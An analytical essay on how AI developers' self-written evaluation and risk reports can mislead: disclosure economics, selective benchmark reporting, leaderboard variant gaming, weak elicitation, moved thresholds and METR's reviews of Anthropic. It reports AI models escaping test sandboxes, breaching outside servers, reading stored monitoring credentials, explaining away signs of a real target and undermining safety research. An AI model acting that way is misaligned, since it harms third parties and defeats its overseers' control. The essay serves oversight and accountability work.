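In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens if readers cannot tell whether a result exists. Take 200 developers, of whom 100 never ran the test. Their models would score 50 on average. The other 100 know their scores, and those below some cutoff, *t*, stay silent. Because scores range evenly from 0 to 100, about *t* developers fall below the cutoff, and their average score is *t*/2. Customers cannot distinguish them from the 100 who never ran the test, so they expect the same score from every silent developer:

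(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*)

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41.4. Roughly 41 developers can therefore hide a poor result among the 100 who have none, and a developer whose model scored 5 is treated as if the model had scored 41.

The same calculation shows how much depends on what readers believe.

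| Developers with no result | Those with a result stay silent if they score below | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Silence about a test result looks suspicious when almost every developer has run the test, so few developers can stay silent without hurting themselves. When hardly any developers have run it, nearly half of those with a result can withhold it and lose nothing.

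A penalty for publishing has a similar effect, even if readers know that every developer has a result. Suppose regulators single out developers that publish, and each one loses the equivalent of 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 is left with 10 if it publishes. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because readers assume it has the average score of everyone below 20. Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. If the penalty rises to 25 points, the cutoff rises to 50, and if the penalty reaches 50 points, no developer gains by publishing.

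Punishing silence can reduce disclosure. A later model, in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), covers sellers who owe buyers damages if they withhold an estimate of what an asset is worth. In the model, sellers disclosed less often when damages were larger or when they were more likely to be caught. This may be because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable.

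### Which assumptions hold for AI models

The unravelling argument fits widely known public benchmarks fairly well. Readers know that a developer could easily have run these benchmarks, and can rerun many of them once the model is on sale. Higher scores are clearly better, so a missing score looks bad.

It fits safety findings much less well. Outsiders don't know how many internal tests a developer ran, and sometimes there is no result to disclose, as with the research tests that Anthropic skipped for Mythos 5.1. A developer can also avoid bad news by not looking for it, which protects its sales and lets it say truthfully that it found nothing. Outsiders also can't easily confirm what a developer does publish.

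Readers also disagree about which results are good. *Silence is Safest* (2018), published on the legal scholarship site CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how a company may do best to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants. A high hacking score might attract a bank that wants to test its defences but alarm the developer's regulator. A low score might do the reverse. If both will read the report, the developer may find it safest to leave the score out.

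Finally, the theory holds only if readers treat silence as bad news. In experiments and real markets, buyers often fail to do this, particularly when the market is complicated. Sellers mostly behave as the theory predicts, so they exploit the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that AI users do not reward fuller reporting either. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted the safety-related terms in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. The counts had almost no relationship with downloads, which explained less than 1 percent of the variation. They varied more with who had made the model. Meta and Google generally wrote more about safety, and Alibaba's Qwen team wrote less.

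Counting terms is a crude measure, since a developer can mention bioweapons without reporting a useful test. The models were also free, and a bank choosing a supplier may read documentation more carefully than a hobbyist downloading a file. Still, the result is no evidence that good documentation made the models popular.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how developers behaved when they had something damaging to report. In July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said that the models were its own and had escaped during testing (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

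By July 31, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI had found that the incident affected more organisations than the company first reported. On August 26, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on an OpenAI technical report, reported that the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

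OpenAI chose to come forward when the victim had already gone public and was looking for the culprit, so silence would not have kept the incident secret. Its disclosure of the break-in at OpenAI itself is better evidence of candour, because no outside victim could have reported that one.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and kept going after recognising that the target was probably real.

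The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had identified all three incidents by the next day, contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The public therefore learned of the first break-in about three months after it happened, but only six days after Anthropic found it. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so it had a better chance of keeping the matter quiet than OpenAI. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found a fourth model that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

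Dye's model helps explain the sequence. Before July 21, readers had little reason to think AI companies had break-ins to report, and Anthropic did not know about its own because it had not looked. After OpenAI's announcement, a rival's silence would have seemed more suspicious. Meta also disclosed an incident in the following weeks. One company's bad news can make it riskier for others to stay quiet or to avoid looking for incidents of their own.

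We can't tell from the incident why Anthropic published. It had already submitted a draft prospectus to the securities regulator, so hiding a break-in from future shareholders would have been dangerous. Any of the victims could also have spoken publicly once the company had contacted them. Anthropic may well have wanted to do the right thing too.

Anthropic's account of the incidents also shows how a developer's stake in its findings can affect how it interprets them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents and expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped on realising that its target was real. It also warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. A month later, it said that the incidents reflected poor operational security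 and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The first interpretation was more flattering to Anthropic, and it was the one readers saw when the news broke, though Anthropic may simply have learned more between the two accounts.

Anthropic was slower to disclose a less technical failure. On July 18, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The public learned of it on October 9, 83 days after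 it happened and less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus.

Outside testers also disclose incidents. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. When an outside tester has the records, the developer can't control whether an incident becomes public. When developers run tests alone, outsiders don't know how many incidents they found and did not report.

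### Whether the pressure grows with the danger

Some people who write about AI safety expect developers' reports to get worse as models become more dangerous. They argue that the higher the true risk, the more a company has to mislead people to claim that it is low. They also expect governments to be more worried and more willing to intervene, so an honest warning would do the company more harm. Developers who believe they are close to winning a decisive race will also be less willing to accept a delay, and may then have reason to keep the truth from governments, the public and even their own staff.

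A developer could easily lose more by publishing a warning than by staying silent and being suspected, if the warning led officials to stop that company while its quieter rivals carried on. Anthropic has described a mild version of this problem in complaining about less transparent competitors. It has also warned that alignment may become harder to measure. If developers more often have no clear result, one with a bad result can hide it more easily.

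The argument holds even if no one lies. The experiments on bargaining suggest that people with more to lose may sincerely read weak evidence as reassuring, and colleagues who share the same stake may not correct them. If a company released a catastrophically misaligned model, most of its employees would probably have believed it was safe.

Developers' recent behaviour fits the prediction less well. Anthropic raised its own risk rating and disclosed break-ins that the victims had not detected, and OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. But both companies still put their models on sale, and the prediction is about findings that would make a company lose its lead or prevent a release, so these cases are a weak test of it.

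Reports may improve as developers use AI to run more experiments and read more transcripts than people could, and as outsiders gain more reason to examine the results. But if critics attack a developer for a poor report and ignore a rival that publishes nothing, they give developers a reason to disclose less. Critics could reduce that risk by asking the rival whether the same thing had happened there.

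## How a report can mislead without a false statement

The second premise of the case against developers writing their own reports is that they choose what to test and what to publish. This matters because reasonable ways of testing the same model often give very different results. A developer can therefore make a model look more capable or less dangerous than it is while publishing only accurate numbers.

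### Which results to print

Suppose two models are equally good and each wins five of ten benchmarks. Each developer can publish a chart of only the five benchmarks it won, showing its own model ahead on every one. Even a weaker model will usually win some benchmarks that its developer can report. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning each benchmark, and the results are independent, it has a 62 percent chance of winning at least three of the ten.

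Readers rarely learn which results a developer left out, so they have to guess from the scores that are missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no developer-reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on two older benchmarks, MMLU and MATH-500. Developers have a good reason to drop MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, because several leading models score above 90 percent and the test hardly separates them. But Indian models get their strongest results on these two benchmarks, and a buyer cannot compare them there with GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The study adds that cost or marketing could also explain a missing score.

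Developers can help by explaining why they dropped a test, as OpenAI did in February 2026 for a set of programming tasks it had published itself (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct programs, so a model's failures on them might not have shown a lack of ability.

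What developers gain by hiding results is hard to measure because nobody else has seen those results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for an effect indirectly by estimating models' overall ability twice, first from nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading developer had publicised, and then from ten that none had. If developers were tuning their models to the publicised tests or printing only their good scores, the models should look more capable on those tests. They did, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of normal progress. About a fifth of random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be chance.

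This is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any single chart. The sample was small, with only nineteen benchmarks. The researchers also counted a benchmark as publicised for every developer once one of them had reported it, so a company that hid its own worst result would barely have affected the estimate.

### Which version to enter

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operator, LMArena, said Meta should have made this clearer.

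Yann LeCun said later, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). The Decoder also reported that the standard version of Maverick did much worse on the site. Skila AI, a news site, reported that it ranked 32nd.

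Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that Meta had tested many more versions. The researchers combined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 individual contests from the site to work out who had made the anonymous entries. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 launch and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A provider could see how all its variants had scored and publish only the one it preferred.

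The best of several scores tends to be too high, because each score depends partly on luck, such as which people voted and what they asked. If a developer enters ten equally good variants and luck follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' true level. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations with two variants and about 2 with 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation was about 11 points, so luck alone would raise the top score among ten equally good variants by about 17 points, and among 27 by about 22. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which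 had done well in their own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues got larger gains from a simulation, but their two accounts of it do not match. In a summary, they report that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text they report that testing 20 raised it by about 50.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new people voted. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error. Even so, a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits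 from that error.

New votes remove the effect of luck but not the real differences between variants. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will find, or train, the model that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most useful one. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site.

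Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclosed this in the paper.

The following month, LMArena (2025) began marking a released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. It also promised a public list of the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that LMArena had quietly dropped, although it had officially listed only 47.

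The company, now called Arena, has since gone further. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Arena also marks every score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*). Developers can still test several variants, and Arena shares the private results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score permanently.

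Arena also has a stronger financial interest than it did when the dispute began. By June 2026, it had annualized revenue of $100 million from detailed evaluations sold to AI developers and other businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Some of its customers therefore make the models it ranks.

### How much help each model gets

Developers usually know how to get the best from their own models, and have less reason to put the same effort into a rival's. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an early example that compares Google's PaLM with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step improves most models' answers, but it often made PaLM's worse. A comparison that used only direct questions would therefore have favoured PaLM, and readers who trusted PaLM's press release would have picked the wrong model for most purposes.

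Results can differ even when two testers describe their methods in the same way. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which Google's Gemini paper reported a score of 71.8 percent on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. Outside researchers who also used five examples reported 65.22 percent.

Developers can also get high scores by using resources and settings that customers do not have. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that the company does not offer to the public. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how it compared its models with competitors'.

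### Questions the model has seen before

A benchmark can also overstate ability if its questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of unfamiliar questions, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions on a test. It gets those 20 right, plus 48 of the other 80, and scores 68 percent. The developer can truthfully report that score without knowing that the training data included test questions.

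This problem, known as contamination, was OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark makers can reduce it by keeping their questions secret, but they must then decide who may see them. OpenAI promoted its o3 model's results on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, when it announced the model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark to be created, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the announcement. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its newest model on the questions. This does not show that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers of the original score did not know to ask whether it had.

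A developer can help readers judge the risk by describing any contamination it finds. Simula noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some of these details, though it still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did.

### When a low score is good news

When a test measures a dangerous ability, a developer may prefer a low score, and it can get one by putting less effort into the test. Suppose a model has a 35 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in four is 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82 percent. A developer that allows only one attempt can truthfully report 35 percent, even though a criminal who can try four times has about an 82 percent chance of success.

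Repeated attempts help less when they are not independent. A model that always solves the same 35 percent of tasks and never solves the others will still score 35 percent after four attempts. The attacker also needs to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy when breaking into a server but harder when planning a biology experiment.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how the number of attempts changed Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skill. The company first reported about 0.15, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. Stein-Perlman also compared two testers' results on the same set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the gap between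 testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman chose his examples because they looked bad, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

The format of the questions can also hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 then scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have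 followed it. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not that the easier one might hide an improvement.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do, so Anthropic tests some helpful-only copies. It is hard to find a clear recent case of a leading developer basing a safety claim only on tests with the safeguards on, partly because few reports fully describe their test conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers on how well they described the testers' access and resources, including whether the safeguards were on. The average score was 0.35 out of 2.

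Safeguards can also mislead outside testers. Simula reported that Anthropic had added a background security measure that makes its models worse at some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. A tester who ran into this measure could easily mistake it for a lack of ability.

### Thresholds and conclusions

A threshold does little to constrain a developer if no particular result would count as crossing it. In 2025 Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, because the model did not "consistently or completely" get people through the most difficult stages. A model could often give substantial help and still not meet that standard. Reed and colleagues compared Google's report with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and found that none of the three specified concrete results that would have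 overturned its conclusions.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also become a matter of opinion when it scores near the top of the available tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

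A developer can effectively move a threshold by changing which tests count or how it runs them. Stein-Perlman found examples of both at Anthropic in 2025. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company stopped treating its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, as a valid way to rule out danger, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. In its next report, on Claude 4, it said its models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier doubts. Anthropic also planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks but allowed only one.

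In other cases, a report gives the results but doesn't explain how they support its conclusion. On three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported for o3, the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were close to being able to. That may have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but OpenAI did not explain how it had reached that conclusion.

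Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made that comparison unfair to them. Even so, readers could now see that the model, though only modestly better than its predecessor, performed at roughly expert level.

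A developer can also publish a worrying result where few people will notice it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that this and other declines in safety appeared "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The comparison alone does not show how serious the problem was, because seven times a very small rate may still be small.

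Finally, a good report may come too late to affect anyone's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at the top of Arena's leaderboard when Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025. The version of Google's report that Reed and colleagues studied came out on June 27, about 12 weeks later. Customers who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in April could not have taken that version into account.

### Motive, haste and immature methods

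Meta's Arena entry is difficult to explain as an accident, because someone had to customise one version for the voters and release another. Leaving out a benchmark after seeing a bad score is also a decision, though whoever makes it may sincerely believe the test was faulty. A developer could easily make most of the other choices without intending to mislead. Extra attempts take time and money, and a team rushing to finish before a launch may run each test once.

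Evaluation methods are also immature. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on AI evaluation, told Transformer that the field was "in disarray" (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). Nobody has established what score on a virology quiz would mean that a model could help someone start an epidemic, so even a scrupulous author would find it hard to set a precise threshold. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) compares the state of AI evaluation to nineteenth-century chemistry, when scientists acting in good faith published conflicting formulas for the same compounds because they had not agreed on atomic weights.

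The omissions that Reed and colleagues found look more careless than strategic. For the virology test, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the format of one biology test, but did not explain what its choice of format meant for another. A company carefully hiding danger would probably have been more consistent. However, this evidence comes from only three reports, which were among the most detailed available at the time.

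Careless errors can bias a report if people check unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. A developer has good reason to look for a fault in the test when its model does badly on a coding benchmark, but it may miss the same fault when the model does badly on a bioweapons test, because there a low score is welcome. The errors that remain in the report will then tend to favour the developer, even if none of them was deliberate.

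Critics have accused safety researchers of the opposite bias. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on AI scheming, in which models secretly pursue their own goals, "interpret cherry-picked results" to make models look dangerous. Authors can use most of the techniques described here to exaggerate a danger as well as to hide it.

Readers can look for signs of each problem without knowing the author's motive.

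| Choice | Innocent explanation | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Printing only good results | The missing test no longer separates leading models | Whether the developer's last report or a rival's includes the test |
| Publishing the best of many variants | Developers need to compare candidates before a release | Whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether its score lasts |
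| Giving its own model more help | Staff know their own model best | Whether each model had the same tools, attempts and computing budget |
| Testing on leaked questions | Old tests are all over the internet | Whether the model does as well on questions written after its training |
| Weak elicitation | More attempts cost time and money | Whether the danger tests allowed as many attempts as the coding tests |
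| Testing only with safeguards on | The tester has access only to the public product | Whether the report names the safeguards that were active |
| Vague thresholds | Nobody knows which score means real danger | Whether the report names a result that would change its conclusion |
| Moving a threshold | The model has outgrown the old test | What the previous report said about the same test |
| Publishing late | The model was ready before the report | The dates of the report and the release |
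| Leaving out the step to the conclusion | The authors think the reasoning is obvious | Whether human scores and an explanation accompany the results |

Readers can compare how a developer runs the tests it wants its model to pass with how it runs the tests it would prefer the model to fail. If the model gets many attempts and the best tools in the coding chapter, but one attempt and few tools in the chapter on dangerous abilities, haste alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the developer clearly knows how to get more out of the model.

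These checks work only if the report contains the necessary details, and most published results lack some of them. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these details and the developers supplied none. Several groups have proposed reporting standards to fill such gaps.

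Even with better reporting, readers would still have to trust the developer for most results. In the same collection, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where more than one organisation had reported a score, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in about half the cases. Some of those differences may have innocent causes, such as different prompts, but readers can't look into them until someone else has run the test.

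## What outsiders found when they checked developers' reports

A developer that chooses which tests to run and which results to report has many ways to make a model look safer than it is. Checking whether developers do this requires comparing their reports with other evidence. Few outsiders have had enough access to do so in detail, and their most thorough checks have been of Anthropic's reports.

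Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers had released with their models to 183 sources that appeared later. Developers wrote little about social effects, and what they wrote was often superficial. Their reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined over time. In interviews, developers' staff said such disclosures tended to get low priority unless they helped win customers or a regulator required them.

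Developers clearly leave a lot out of their reports, but readers can notice an omission, such as a report with nothing about bias. An understated risk is harder to spot, and an outsider usually needs the developer's own evidence to detect one. METR has had some of that evidence for several of Anthropic's risk reports.

### The 2025 pilot report

In its pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 could help cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, such as hiding flaws in code to help a future model or copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic argued that all nine were unlikely because the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

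METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers: an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's verdict was likely to depend on, then asked follow-up questions, including how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

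METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and agreed about all nine pathways. Its main objection was to Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic expected a model with bad intentions to reveal them in its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. METR thought that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down. This made METR slightly less confident that the risk was very low, but did not change its conclusion.

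METR also found smaller points on which Anthropic had been too easily reassured. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking the model as evidence of its limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence at all. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it was, and METR replied that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. These mistakes favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but reviewers who look for holes in a safety argument will mostly find mistakes that favour its conclusion.

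An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. The final version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had revised the report. The pilot therefore shows how well a developer can write about itself when an informed critic reads the drafts, but it is weaker evidence about reports that a developer writes alone.

### The February 2026 report

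METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's next report. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from its survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The survey covered only 16 employees, so each answer accounted for about 6 percentage points, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey also offered only coarse answer choices and framed its questions badly. METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

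METR also thought the overall argument had a gap. Anthropic had focused on whether the model could fully automate research, but well before that point, AI could speed up research a great deal and so bring the danger sooner.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. If METR had only had Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

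Outsiders therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. We might expect this from people who already believe the answer and stop looking for evidence once they are satisfied, but also from people in a hurry.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote one review of the original and another of the expected changes. It published both and recommended the first. METR (2026) did the same for a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, reviewing the versions of February 11 and March 3. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how good the developer's work was before an outsider helped improve it.

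### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

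The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is a factor of two. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it if its models are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

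This time METR had much more information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to believe. An outsider without access to those scores would have had less reason to question Anthropic's wording.

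Several estimates of the speed-up are now in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's private central estimate in the August report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | How much faster Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen since October 2025 than they did before |
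| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same, under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | The same, with other developers' models included |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) | METR's overall judgment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026 |
| About 12 | How much faster the best internal model made Anthropic's staff at their own work, by their own account in informal polls |

The staff's answer is so much higher partly because how quickly models improve depends on more than researchers' speed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains this with a simple calculation. Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. Suppose better methods normally provide 60 percent of the progress and extra computing power provides the other 40. To double total progress from 100 to 200 without buying computing power any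 faster, methods would have to provide 160 instead of 60, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work about seven times as fast (2.7²). Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

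A researcher who feels seven times faster could therefore be right even though the company's progress has only doubled. This is another reason to distrust staff surveys as a measure of how close a company is to the threshold.

Anthropic had announced that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Under the model in the example above, doubling researchers' output would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and total progress about 1.25 times as fast. Kwa's estimate was therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that the factor was still below two.

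### Whether Anthropic understated the speed-up

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording left out Anthropic's own view that the true figure might be higher. Readers therefore couldn't tell how unsure the company was about being below the threshold.

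However, the public statement did match Anthropic's best guess, and there are good arguments that the company had not crossed its threshold even if METR's main estimate is correct.

METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose the index used to measure progress rose by an average of 10 points a year, but by 12 in its best stretch. A rise of 19 points in a year would then be 1.9 times the average rate but only about 1.6 times the best. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

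It is also unclear whether AI contributed enough to the extra speed to meet the second condition, which requires only that AI is plausibly the reason. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed, so if Anthropic's progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its share prospectus, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

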